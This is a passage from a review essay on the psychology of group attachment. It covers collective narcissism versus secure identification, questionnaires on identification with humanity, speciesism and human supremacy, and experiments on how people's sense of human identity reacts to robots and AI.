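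- Her neighbour has average feelings about the town and hardly cares what anyone thinks of it (1.67 below average on narcissism). His residual is also 1.
- Colin adores the town (2 above average) and is furious that nobody appreciates it (1.67 above average on narcissism). His residual is 1 as well.

All three are equally secure by this measure, but only Ruth resembles the person psychologists have in mind when they write about secure identification. The neighbour is closer to indifferent, and Colin is the sort of person the concept was meant to exclude. A regression weight of −0.20 can therefore be accurate for satisfaction at a given level of narcissism, but we can't infer from it how tolerant people like Ruth are or whose beliefs a debunking argument would affect.

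The adjustment also changes what narcissism means. Golec de Zavala and colleagues interpret narcissism without satisfaction as a sense of entitlement that lacks the comfort of belonging to a valuable group. This differs somewhat from Fromm's account, in which the poor and powerless nationalist was attached to the nation because it made him feel wonderful.

Defenders of the method reply that psychologists already treat individual self-esteem in this way. Self-esteem and narcissism overlap, and once researchers separate them, narcissism predicts more aggression and antisocial behaviour while self-esteem predicts less. Cichocka adds that an indirect measure is harder to fake, because participants who want to look good don't know which combination of answers would make them appear secure. Golec de Zavala also found, in three samples, that answers to the narcissism and satisfaction questions fell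 into two separate clusters, so the two sets of questions don't measure the same thing. But she warns in the same paper that regression weights for strongly correlated predictors may be specific to a sample.

If both scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.60, about 15 per cent of people will be above average in satisfaction and below average in narcissism, or roughly three in ten of the more satisfied half. The objection that secure identification describes no actual person therefore goes too far. Researchers could identify these people and test whether they are more tolerant than the rest, and the result would be far easier to interpret than a residual. The studies described here can still be criticised because most of them did not do this and reported on the residual as if it were a kind of person.

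Psychologists also dispute whether collective narcissists are as fragile as the word "defensive" implies. In 2009, Golec de Zavala and colleagues looked for hidden doubts about the nation with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair images with pleasant or unpleasant words. Among 262 Polish students, collective narcissism had almost no correlation with how readily they paired Polish symbols with pleasant words (−0.05). Students with less favourable automatic reactions scored somewhat higher on collective narcissism, as predicted, but only if they openly rated Poland highly.

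The researchers called this result preliminary, citing doubts about the test and mixed evidence for the parallel idea that individual narcissists hide low self-esteem. The same students' beliefs about Poland's reputation also didn't fit the theory neatly. Collective narcissism was unrelated to whether they thought other people respected Poland (a correlation of 0.07) until the researchers adjusted for the students' own opinion of the country. The experiments on criticism are better evidence of defensiveness, although people can be quick to take offence without having hidden doubts.

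Evidence about causes is thinner still. Cichocka describes one longitudinal study in Poland in which collective narcissism and secure identification both predicted people's later attitudes toward out-groups, while earlier attitudes did not predict either form of attachment. This makes it less likely that people become hostile first and then adopt a kind of patriotism that suits their hostility. But as Marchlewska and colleagues pointed out in 2020, nobody had yet experimentally changed collective narcissism or secure identification directly. Experiments had instead changed people's sense of control, their self-esteem or what they heard foreigners say about their country. It remained possible that tolerant people find it easier to identify securely with their country, and that teaching secure identification would not make anyone more tolerant.

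## Scales for attachment to humanity and belief in human superiority, 2012–2025

While some psychologists were separating national pride into its components, others were asking people how much they cared about human beings everywhere, or whether they thought humans ranked above animals. This second group wasn't studying narcissism, but their questionnaires provide much of the available evidence on how people feel about their own species.

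### Caring about people everywhere

McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) introduced the Identification With All Humanity Scale in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*. They wanted to measure how deeply people care about all humans and not just their own group. The psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow had considered such caring a mark of maturity. Respondents answer each of the scale's nine questions three times, about people in their community, in their country and all over the world. They rate, for example, how close they feel to each group, how often they call its members "we", and how much they want to help them when they are in need.

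*The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) describes two ways of scoring the answers. The "raw" score is the average of the answers about people all over the world, from 1 to 5. Because some respondents feel warmly about everybody, researchers often also calculate a "pure" score. They predict each person's raw score from their answers about community and country, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. Psychologists use a similar residual score for secure identification.

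The pure score also has the same drawback, since it shows whether people care about humanity more than their other loyalties would lead us to expect, but not whether they care very much. Suppose that the predicted score for humanity is 1 plus half of a person's average for community and country. Ruth averages 4.5 for her town and country, so her predicted score is 3.25, and if her actual score is 4, she is 0.75 above it. A neighbour who averages 2 has a predicted score of 2, so he is also 0.75 above it if he scores 2.75 for humanity, which is below the midpoint of the scale.

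*In search of the super-humane (those who identify with all of humanity)* (Jarrett, 2012) summarises the ten studies in which McFarland and colleagues tested the scale. Scores were stable over ten weeks, and members of Human Rights Watch and the Church World Service, a relief charity, scored particularly high. High scorers valued American and Afghan lives more equally and knew more about humanitarian problems. In an online study of thousands of people, they were more willing to give to international charities, even after the researchers allowed for ethnocentrism.

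Respondents may know which answers make them look good. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* reports that many people seem to think a morally mature person would identify with all humanity, even when they don't do so themselves. Close friends and relatives had a good idea of how a person would score, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may have heard the person describe themselves in the same flattering way.

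Later researchers found that most of the questions fall into two clusters. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* calls them "bond", which covers closeness and the use of "we", and "concern", which covers wanting to help. According to *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, the questions about helping, responsibility and loyalty strongly influence what the scale predicts. People who say they want to help strangers in need can be expected to support charities that do so. Bond is closer to what social psychologists usually mean by identification, but there is less evidence for it.

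An experiment by David Sparkman and colleagues strengthened Americans' sense of a bond with all humanity without increasing their concern for humanity or their intention to take precautions against spreading COVID-19. The experiment appears in *Global human identification* (McFarland, Hamer and Hackett, 2023), a collection of thirteen studies.

Attachment to humanity doesn't seem to depend on living in a rich, cosmopolitan society. Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WEIRD societies*, compared 9,807 people in 45 countries and found fairly small differences overall. Identification was strongest in India, South Africa and Ghana, and it was higher in countries with more traditional values and a lower quality of life. The researchers had expected traditional values to go with weaker identification. These results don't test Fromm's theory that hardship makes people more narcissistic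 about their groups, because they compare whole countries and none of the questions concerns pride.

### Ranking humans above animals

In *Why do right-wing adherents engage in more animal exploitation and meat consumption?*, Dhont and Hodson (2014) measured human supremacy beliefs, the view that humans rank above other animals and may rule or use them. Three of the scale's six items express this view directly, including "Animals are inferior to humans" and a statement that there is nothing unusual about humans dominating other species. The other three call for more equal treatment of humans and animals, and agreeing with them lowers the score.

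Two successive samples of 260 and 489 adults, nearly all of them Belgian, completed the scale. Its internal consistency was high, at 0.89 and 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. People who scored higher were much more accepting of practices such as testing cosmetics on rabbits (correlations of 0.54 and 0.58) and ate more meat (0.34 and 0.42).

Dhont and Hodson regard belief in human supremacy as a "legitimizing myth", meaning a belief that justifies a hierarchy people already want. If they are right, the belief has the kind of cause that a debunking argument needs. But the correlations between supremacy beliefs and social dominance orientation, the preference for group hierarchy, were only 0.18 and 0.26. Squared, these mean that the two measures share about 3 and 7 per cent of their variation, so most of the differences in how strongly people believe in human superiority must have some other source.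 The surveys also took place at a single point in time, so they can't show which attitude came first. A later study of 219 Americans, summarised by TABLE, a platform for debate about food, found that supremacy beliefs did predict who would exclude animals from moral concern over 16 months, which is evidence about the belief's effects but doesn't show where it comes from.

Some evidence suggests that a taste for ranking is involved. Krings, Dhont and Salmen (2021), in *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals*, asked 196 British adults to rate how obliged they felt to show moral concern for various animals, from 1 to 7. People with a weak belief in human supremacy rated pets such as dogs and cats 0.69 points higher than animals we eat, such as pigs and turkeys. Among people with a strong belief, the gap was 1.34 points. The pattern also appeared in a second sample, and the researchers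 found that diet and social dominance orientation didn't explain it. Pride in being human is not a reason to rank dogs so far above pigs. Another possibility is that people who think animals are inferior feel free to follow their affections.

The belief also goes with prejudice against other people. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (2024) used a survey of more than 56,000 people in 46 European countries. Those who objected to having neighbours of another race, for example, were more likely to agree that humans were meant to rule over nature. Faunalytics' *Devaluation Of Animals Is Linked To Devaluation Of Humans* points out that the survey dates from 2008 and has only this one statement about animals or nature. The statement is ambiguous because a person who believes God gave humans dominion over nature may agree with it but see dominion as a duty of care.

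### Money and envelopes

The word "speciesism" came into use in the 1970s as a deliberate parallel to racism and sexism. It means giving beings different moral weight because of their species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, turned it into a six-item Speciesism Scale, which people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- Animals always count for less than humans, morally.
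- Humans have the right to use animals however they want.
- Keeping animals in circuses for entertainment is acceptable.
- Trading animals like possessions is acceptable.
- Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights (agreeing lowers the score).
- Medical experiments on animals are acceptable even if we would not perform them on any human.

The scale's internal consistency ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across samples. When 333 people answered it again after four weeks, their two scores correlated at 0.88, so it measures a stable attitude.

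Among 242 Americans, speciesism correlated with racism (0.32), sexism (0.41), homophobia (0.17) and social dominance orientation (0.42), which is a preference for hierarchy. When Caviola and colleagues controlled for social dominance orientation, the correlation with speciesism fell to 0.01 for racism, 0.04 for homophobia and 0.20 for sexism. In this sample, speciesists were more racist only to the extent that they had a stronger general preference for hierarchy. They also tended to have less empathic concern, which is sympathy for people in trouble, and controlling for social dominance orientation reduced that correlation only from −0.46 to −0.31.

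Caviola and colleagues then tested people's behaviour by asking 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities in each of three pairings, promising to give away $100 of real money in the same proportions. On average, participants gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals. They gave 72 to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, and 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs. People who scored higher on speciesism favoured humans and dogs more strongly, and their beliefs about each group's intelligence and capacity to suffer didn't fully explain this pattern. Participants as a whole rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled humans.

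The money wasn't the participants' own, so the next study required some effort. Each of 99 students in Britain chose one of two sealed envelopes and wrote comments on the campaign material inside. One envelope held material from a project seeking legal rights for chimpanzees, and the other held material from shelters for homeless people. The 33 students who chose the chimpanzees averaged 2.73 on the Speciesism Scale, and the 66 who chose the shelters averaged 3.31. All the students had filled in the scale beforehand, so some may have chosen the envelope that seemed consistent with their answers.

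The students who chose the shelters also had more empathic concern than the others (5.58 against 5.18) and a weaker preference for hierarchy (2.14 against 2.72). The correlations among the Americans would suggest the opposite. Caviola and colleagues advise against making much of the hierarchy result, because scores in the student sample were heavily skewed, and neither difference appeared in an online pilot. Still, empathic concern could plausibly lead someone to choose the homeless.

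### Moral reasons for putting humans first

Such a person might have good reasons. She might think that we owe more to fellow humans, as we owe more to our own children than to other people's, that humans have more to lose when they die, or that severe mental disability is a misfortune for a human in a way that lacking language is not for a chimpanzee. Hopster (2019) notes in *The Speciesism Debate* that ethicists still disagree about whether favouring one's own species is a prejudice.

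Caviola and colleagues consider several such reasons and find them incomplete. If intelligence or the ability to take part in moral life were what mattered, people should not put a severely disabled human ahead of a more intelligent chimpanzee, but they do. This is a good argument against those two explanations, but a weaker one against a duty to fellow humans, which covers the disabled person and not the chimpanzee. Opponents of speciesism will reply that a duty to one's own species is the very prejudice they object to, and a questionnaire can't settle who is right. A post about the scale from Oxford's Uehiro Centre treats what to make of the findings as "a separate, moral question".

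Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, had some participants think emotionally and others deliberatively. They suggest that people like animals when they follow their feelings but give humans higher moral status when they deliberate. If so, the preference for humans doesn't look much like wounded pride, which one would expect to be strongest when people follow their feelings. Fromm would answer that people are good at finding reasons for flattering beliefs, and deliberation gives them time to do it.

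A moderate defender of human priority may not score high. For example, someone might answer 6 to the statements that animals always count for less and that medical experiments on them are acceptable, but 2 to the statements about circuses, trade and using animals however we want. If she also supports rights for chimpanzees, which counts as another 2, she averages 3.33. That is a little below the mean of 3.64 in the sample of 1,108 Americans that Caviola and colleagues used to develop the scale. To score near the top, a person has to approve of keeping animals in circuses and treating them as possessions. Even a score that high need not be defensive, because the person may never have given animals much thought.

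Thinking that humans are special is also probably too common, and begins too early, to be a sign of defensiveness. The Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* reports that a comparison of several cultures found that the belief that human thinking is unique appears early in childhood and remains stable throughout life.

### Feeling similar to animals

*Uncovering and targeting individual differences predicting identification with all humanity*, a 2025 preprint, reports that people who saw themselves as more similar to animals identified more with all humanity. This suggests that people can feel attached to humanity without believing in human superiority. Hope for society, by contrast, was associated with identification with community and country, and a belief that people everywhere have similar morals was associated with identification with community, country and all humanity.

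The preprint also includes an experiment with tasks designed to strengthen each of these feelings. The task about similarity to animals increased people's identification with their community and had a smaller effect on their identification with all humanity. This is puzzling because similarity to animals had otherwise predicted attachment to humanity and not to the community. Perhaps the task made people feel friendlier in general.

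In *I am not an animal—I am an American*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) found a matching pattern for narrower groups. People who felt less similar to animals considered their cultural group more important to them and had more negative views of outsiders. They also defended their culture's worldview more after the researchers reminded them of death. Lifshin and colleagues explain this with terror management theory, according to which people cling to their culture partly to manage their fear of death. Animals are an unwelcome reminder that people die too. On this account, insisting on the difference between humans and animals can be defensive, but people end up defending their nation rather than their species.

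However, people can feel similar to animals and still think humans are superior. The preprint therefore gives only indirect evidence that people can be attached to humanity without believing in human superiority.

In research with 4,032 people, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that longtermists, who put great weight on the welfare of future generations, identified more with all humans than other people did and also gave nature more moral weight. These group averages don't show whether the same longtermists were above average in both respects.

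The same caution applies to social dominance orientation. Speciesism rises with it and identification with humanity falls with it, according to the review of earlier studies in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*. These two relationships don't establish that people who identify more with humanity are less speciesist. If identification correlates with social dominance orientation at −0.30, then given the 0.42 for speciesism, the correlation between speciesism and identification could be anything from about −0.99 to 0.74. Researchers would have to give both questionnaires to the same people to find out.

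It is also unclear whether seeing animals as more like humans makes people kinder to one another. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which pointing out similarities between animals and humans increased moral concern for marginalised groups of people. However, *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (2024) reports the result stated in its title. The evidence does support the claim that people can feel kinship with animals and still feel attached to humanity. Ruth should welcome this, since she wants people to run their own affairs and has never said that they are better than everyone else.

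### The missing scale

The table compares these questionnaires with the Collective Narcissism Scale.

| Scale | Concern for humans | Superiority over others | Entitlement to rule | Need for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification With All Humanity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human supremacy beliefs | No | Yes, over animals | Partly: domination is normal | No |
| Speciesism Scale | No | Yes, over animals | Yes: a right to use animals | No |
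| Collective Narcissism Scale | No | Partly: the group is special | Partly: a major say in the world | Yes |

None of the three scales about humanity includes recognition, so none of them measures collective narcissism. Questions about animals could hardly include it, because collective narcissists resent others for withholding the respect they believe their group deserves, and animals have no such respect to withhold. The scales also leave out humanity's agency. Wanting humans to decide their own future is different from thinking that they may do as they like with other species.

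Dhont and Hodson's survey includes a demand for respect in a separate set of items about the threat from vegetarianism, one of which is that vegetarians should have more respect for "our traditional eating customs". The group that feels slighted is a country of meat-eaters, and the people withholding respect are other humans. Scores on these items correlated only modestly with belief in human supremacy, at 0.18 and 0.30, so many people who rank humans above animals don't feel very aggrieved.

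Psychologists have no established scale for collective narcissism about humanity. *Unveiling the relationships between eco-anxiety, psychological symptoms and anthropocentric narcissism* includes a questionnaire on anthropocentric narcissism, defined as a tendency to put human interests before those of other living things and the environment. This definition is closer to speciesism than to collective narcissism, and it doesn't mention recognition. *COVID-19: Why Do People Refuse Vaccination?* measured collective narcissism and identification with all humanity in the same Polish survey, but the narcissism questions were about Poland.

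The middle column below gives examples of statements that a suitable scale might include. No researcher has tested these statements. They adapt items about nations and other groups from *A Small Price to Pay*, from *Narcissism, national narcissism, COVID-19 conspiracy belief, and social media use*, and from the work of Golec de Zavala.

| Existing item, in brief | Illustrative item about humans | Who might agree |
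|---|---|---|
| Britain deserves special treatment | Human beings deserve special treatment | Colin, but also anyone who thinks humans matter more than animals |
| The world would be better if Britain had a major say | The world would be better if human beings had the major say in it | Colin and Ruth |
| I get angry when others criticise my group | I get angry when people say that machines outdo human beings | Colin |
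| I won't be satisfied until Poland gets the respect it deserves | I won't be satisfied until admirers of AI give human beings the respect they deserve | Colin |
| I am glad to belong to my nation (in-group satisfaction) | I am glad to be a human being | Nearly everyone |

Researchers couldn't simply replace "Britain" with "humanity" in the second item. A Briton who wants Britain to have a major say wants it to influence other countries, but a person who wants humans to have the major say may only want them to govern themselves, so a literal translation would count Ruth's attachment to agency as narcissism. The last item has a different problem. Poles can compare themselves with Germans and can emigrate, but few people have ever wondered whether they would rather not be human, and if almost everyone agrees with a statement, it can't measure how they differ.

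Respondents could misinterpret even the word "humanity". Hamer and colleagues point out that people have mainly used it for good qualities such as kindness, and they included the phrase "people all over the world" in their study partly because respondents might understand it more easily. Someone who agrees that humanity deserves more respect may only mean that people should be nicer to each other.

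Without a scale for narcissism about humanity, researchers also can't measure secure identification with humanity in the usual way, which is to remove the overlap between identification and narcissism. People who score high on identification with all humanity say they care about people everywhere, but their scores don't show whether they also need humanity to be admired.

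## What happens to human identity when AI is the out-group, 2017–2026

Unlike animals, machines can now compete with people for jobs and pass for human, so psychologists have asked whether people treat machines as a rival group.

In 2017, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck distinguished between the threat robots pose to people's jobs, safety and resources and the threat to human identity, meaning the sense that humans are unique. A translator who is losing customers to software has reason to fear for her income. A retired colleague with a good pension does not, but he may still feel that humans have lost something special when a machine translates Proust as well as he did. People in their study found robots that could act on their own threatening in both ways. The study came out five years before ChatGPT, but researchers studying AI still use the distinction.

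People who feel their group is threatened may become defensive about it and may also feel closer to its other members. Researchers have found some evidence of both reactions to machines.

### Robots and human solidarity

Fromm hoped that people would take pride in humanity rather than in their own nation, and he assumed that humanity had no rival. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested whether a rival would help. They reasoned that people of different races and religions seem more alike next to a robot, so thinking about robots might make people less prejudiced.

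The researchers first surveyed 181 people. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and about people of other races, religions and sexual orientations (a correlation of −0.18). The relationship held when they controlled for age, gender and political conservatism, but before doing so they subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. This corrects for people who give high ratings to everything, but it also makes negative correlations more likely, because anyone who is above their own average on one question must be below it on another.

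Experiments are better evidence, and Jackson and colleagues ran five. In one, 323 people read either that robots were taking over human jobs or that robots were a passing fad. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs were a little more tolerant, rejecting an average of 0.38 out of four human out-groups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 among the other readers. There was no neutral article, so the one about the fad may have made its readers less tolerant instead.

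In another experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of human out-groups as doctors, politicians or spouses for their children. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the humans about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. They may have felt closer to other humans, or the humans may simply have seemed better in comparison with a robot.

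In a third experiment, 729 people acted as treasurers of an imaginary future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among workers whose photographs they saw. On average, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers when all the workers were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could easily be due to chance. An equal share would have been $100 each, so even the largest of these gaps was small.

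The last two experiments tested whether a common human identity explained the results. In one, 583 people wrote about either the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve groups, such as Muslims, Asian Americans and left-wing extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate box. Those who had written about robots put one more group in their own box, on average. People who put more groups in their own box were less prejudiced, but those who had written about robots were no less prejudiced than the rest.

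In the other study, 607 people chose how far a circle labelled "You" should overlap with a circle labelled "Humanity". Reading about robots increased the overlap by 0.65 on a six-step scale and raised ratings of human out-groups by about 5 points out of 100. But the text also prompted readers to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which is a fairly strong hint about the expected answer.

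The effect on prejudice averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation across the six studies. But in data that the same researchers gathered from 37 countries, prejudice grew more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of this. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may unite when they see robots as a distinct group, but not when they see automation as a change in the economy, as with a self-checkout machine. A worker who doesn't realise he lost his job to automation may blame immigrants.

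Starting in 2020, psychologists at Tsinghua University in Beijing looked for a similar pattern in surveys. They expected people who understood AI to see it as an out-group and therefore to identify more with humanity. Among 806 Chinese adults, experience with AI correlated at 0.30 with identification with humanity. In a later survey of 981 adults, the relationship had a regression weight of 0.14 after controlling for age, education, travel abroad and the belief that AI would replace human jobs. People who thought that AI was humanlike and close to human ability also identified more with humanity (0.21).

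These are correlations, and people who work with AI may have had an international outlook to begin with. The researchers also used "experience" in an unusual sense, since three of their five questions concern technical matters such as machine-learning methods and programming tools. Everyday use of voice assistants and face recognition was not associated with stronger identification.

The scoring makes the results still harder to interpret. In most of these surveys, the researchers subtracted each person's identification with Chinese people from their identification with humanity, which has a similar drawback to the "pure" score on the humanity scale. After the outbreak of COVID-19, for example, Chinese respondents' difference score fell because they identified more strongly with China, even though they identified with humanity about as strongly as before. In a final survey, the researchers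 used identification with humanity alone and found correlations of 0.36 among 90 Chinese and 0.71 among 87 Americans. The American correlation is surprisingly high, and may be partly due to people who gave high answers to every question.

### Changing what counts as human

People can also respond to a rival by deciding that its strengths don't matter much. Students at a school that always loses at football may decide that theirs is really a musical school. Social psychologists call this social creativity, and *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) describes three experiments on whether people do it when machines seem able to think. The paper uses "agency" to mean an individual's capacity to think and act, which is different from humanity's agency.

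In the first experiment, 240 Chinese adults read either a text saying that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, a text saying that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, or nothing. They then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 after the text about capable robots, 5.20 after the text about limited ones, and 5.01 with no text.

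The second experiment, with 350 people, measured distinctiveness threat, the sense that what sets one's group apart is being blurred or lost. People who read about capable robots reported more of it (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7), and this statistically accounted for part of the change in their ratings of agency. Their ratings of qualities such as emotions, desires and personality didn't change. In the third experiment, 330 people read that robots' agency was either similar to humans' or fundamentally different. Those who read that it was similar rated agency as less essential for humans, but which text people read explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variation.

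The researchers conclude that people play down agency to keep humanity distinct. If they are right, a threat to human identity could weaken the wish for human authorship. Colin, for example, might stop resenting the software, say that any machine can add up but people are special because of their feelings, and lose interest in who sets the budget.

However, the question asked people to compare humans with robots. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan might reasonably think that planning is now more essential for robots but no less essential for humans. That would also lower her rating, without any defensive motive. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* also acknowledges that in earlier studies, in contrast, people who thought about AI did not play down the abilities that machines shared. It suggests that this was because those studies asked about abilities such as calculation,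 which people had long associated with machines.

### Threat, "we" and zero-sum beliefs

Simply telling people that AI made something can increase their sense of threat. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball shot. Some saw a good video and others a faulty one, and the researchers told them that either AI or a professional video maker had produced it. The good video was the same under both labels.

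People who believed AI had made the video reported more negative emotions about its source (2.65 versus 1.88 out of 7) and a greater threat to human identity (4.20 versus 3.53). The label had no reliable effect on perceived threats to jobs and resources, and faults in the video did not reliably affect any of these reactions.

The label had a reliable effect on identity threat (to people's sense of being special) but not on economic threat (to their livelihoods). A direct test of whether the two effects differed would be stronger evidence that the label threatened only identity. Scores for the two kinds of threat also correlated at 0.80, so most people who felt one also felt the other. The researchers dropped another 37 people who gave the wrong answer about who had made the video, which may have left a sample unusually attentive to the label.

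Gabbiadini and colleagues found that people who felt identity threat were less inclined to use AI. But identity threat no longer helped predict intentions to use AI once they accounted for people's anxiety about dealing with it.

People who feel threatened by AI may be responding to a real threat. One item on the economic threat scale is that the growing use of AI is causing people to lose jobs, and an economist might agree after looking at employment figures. One of the Chinese questions about distinctiveness threat is whether robots are blurring the boundary between humans and machines, and an engineer who is proud of her robots might agree. A high score shows what people think machines are doing, but not whether they are right or whether they mind because their pride is hurt.

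People may also notice more dangers when they think as members of a group. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) connects saying "we" rather than "I" with seeing AI as more threatening. Someone who asks what AI will do to "us" rather than "me" may think of elections, schools and wars, and not only of their own job. Such a wider view of the risks need not involve any pride in the group.

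Some people hold the zero-sum belief that whatever AI gains, humans lose. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which this belief increased people's aversion to AI by making them see it as a greater threat to human identity. They responded defensively, denying that AI was competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior or did tasks that humans also do. It was weaker when the tasks were dangerous, presumably because few people feel diminished when a machine does such work. Wang presented the studies as a conference poster, and its abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the belief matters.

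Denying that an AI is competent looks defensive when it plainly is. But the belief that AI can gain only at humans' expense may be correct, depending on what is at stake. Admiration isn't zero-sum, because a town can admire both its budgeting software and its former treasurers. Authority often is, because the townspeople lose the final say over the budget if the software has it. A resident could therefore see that decision as zero-sum without needing anyone to think well of humans.

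None of these researchers measured collective narcissism or secure identification, although several measured something close to them.

| Research | What the researchers measured | Why this is neither attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck | Threats to human identity, jobs and safety | People can perceive a threat without wanting recognition |
| Jackson and colleagues | Closeness to other humans, prejudice | People can feel close to humanity with or without needing others to admire it |
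| The Tsinghua surveys | Identification with humanity, experience with AI | The scale has no questions about recognition |
| *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Distinctiveness threat, importance of agency | The questions concern what humans are like, not how people feel about being human |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | Emotions, threats, anxiety about AI | People can perceive a threat without wanting recognition |
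| *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* | Use of "we" or "I", perceived threat | Secure and resentful people both say "we" |
| Wang | Zero-sum beliefs, threat to identity | Gains and losses need not involve recognition |

### Mistaken for a rival

Whitney Houston once greeted a concert audience in Lisbon with "Hi Spain!" Researchers included the incident in a 90-second video for *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, a set of four experiments on how people react when outsiders confuse their country with a historical rival. They call this kind of confusion categorisation threat. Unlike distinctiveness threat, it comes from other people. A Portuguese viewer may be sure that Portugal is nothing like Spain and still be annoyed that a foreigner can't tell them apart.

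The researchers measured national collective narcissism and national in-group satisfaction. Portuguese participants watched either the video about Spain or one about the health benefits of turmeric. Some Polish participants watched a video of foreigners confusing Poland with Russia, including Justin Bieber, who was on his way to Warsaw and excited about visiting Russia. Others watched the turmeric video, a video about bicycle lanes along the Russian border, or one about similarities between Poles and Russians. The table gives average scores out of 7.

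| Participants | Narcissism after the mistake | Narcissism after other videos | Satisfaction after the mistake | Satisfaction after other videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 Portuguese | 4.43 | 3.88 | 5.63 | 5.37 |
| 609 Portuguese | 4.08 | 3.88 | 5.68 | 5.48 |
| 332 Poles | 4.45 | 4.00 (bicycle lanes), 4.01 (turmeric) | 5.38 | 5.35 (bicycle lanes), 5.22 (turmeric) |
| 455 Poles | 4.44 | 4.05 (bicycle lanes), 4.25 (similarities) | 5.20 | 5.13 (bicycle lanes), 5.18 (similarities) |

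Narcissism was reliably higher after the mistake in all four experiments, while satisfaction was reliably higher only in the second. When the researchers combined the results, seeing the mistake had a small effect on narcissism (0.12) and a smaller one on satisfaction (0.06).

To measure the change in secure identification, we have to remove the overlap between narcissism and satisfaction. They correlated at about 0.53, so we would expect a rise of 0.12 in narcissism to come with a rise of 0.53 × 0.12, or about 0.06, in satisfaction, which is what the researchers found. Satisfaction at a given level of narcissism therefore hardly changed. The mistake seems to have increased defensive attachment but left secure attachment about the same.

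People who saw the mistake were also slightly more hostile to the rival country (a combined correlation of 0.09). The researchers collected the Polish data before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which would presumably have outweighed any effect of a short video.

The video about similarities didn't reliably raise collective narcissism compared with the one about bicycle lanes, but it didn't persuade viewers that Poles and Russians were more alike either. So a convincing demonstration of similarity might still provoke collective narcissism, even if no outsider made a mistake.

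These experiments concern nations, so applying them to machines is an inference. The closest parallel would be a human whom others mistake for a machine. Suppose the local newspaper prints a page from one of Colin's old ledgers and praises it as an example of what AI can do. The newspaper would be praising his work but crediting the wrong group, and Colin would be as angry as any Portuguese fan of Whitney Houston.

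Machines that people mistake for humans could have a similar effect. Someone who talks to a machine for ten minutes and thinks it is a person has failed to notice anything that sets humans apart. Golec de Zavala et al. (2019, *Political Psychology*) argue that collective narcissists want their group to stand out clearly and favourably from other groups and fear that it doesn't. If some people feel this way about humanity, they would take every such mistake as a sign that others can't see what is special about it.

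The parallel may not hold. People who mistake machines for humans are themselves human, whereas the people who confused Portugal with Spain were foreigners. A mistake by a member of your own group may be easier to forgive, or it may seem like a betrayal. Portugal and Spain also have centuries of rivalry, while Gabbiadini and colleagues point out that AI has no shared history or collective identity and that people may not see it as a social group. But a history of rivalry may not be necessary. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* cites earlier research in which people disliked being put in the wrong group even when researchers had invented the groups.

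A test would be fairly simple. Participants could watch a critic read a human-written poem and attribute it either to a human or to AI, then answer questions about whether humanity gets the recognition it deserves. This would improve on the turmeric video because the critic and poem would stay the same and only the attribution would differ.

### Competence and kindness

Żemojtel-Piotrowska et al. (2021), in *We will rescue Italy but we dislike the European Union*, distinguish between agentic collective narcissists, who think their group is exceptionally powerful, and communal collective narcissists, who think it is exceptionally friendly. "Agentic" here refers to power and competence, so someone can be an agentic collective narcissist about humanity without caring whether humans decide their own future.

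Communal collective narcissists may pride themselves on their country's tolerance and be furious when foreigners call it intolerant. Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues (2021) developed a questionnaire for this kind of narcissism with 856 people in *Communal collective narcissism* and tested it in three further studies. In one of them, with 250 people, communal collective narcissists belittled out-groups that threatened their group's reputation for kindness, but not those that threatened the group in other ways. In another, with 664 people, communal narcissism better predicted attitudes to matters such as humanitarian aid, while agentic narcissism better predicted support for military aggression. None of these studies measured narcissism about humanity.

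If the same pattern holds for machines, an AI that proves theorems or balances budgets better than people should provoke mainly agentic collective narcissism. Someone who thinks humans are special because they are kind would have less reason to mind. A chatbot that seems more patient and sympathetic than a human should provoke the communal kind instead. Both predictions are inferences from research on human groups.

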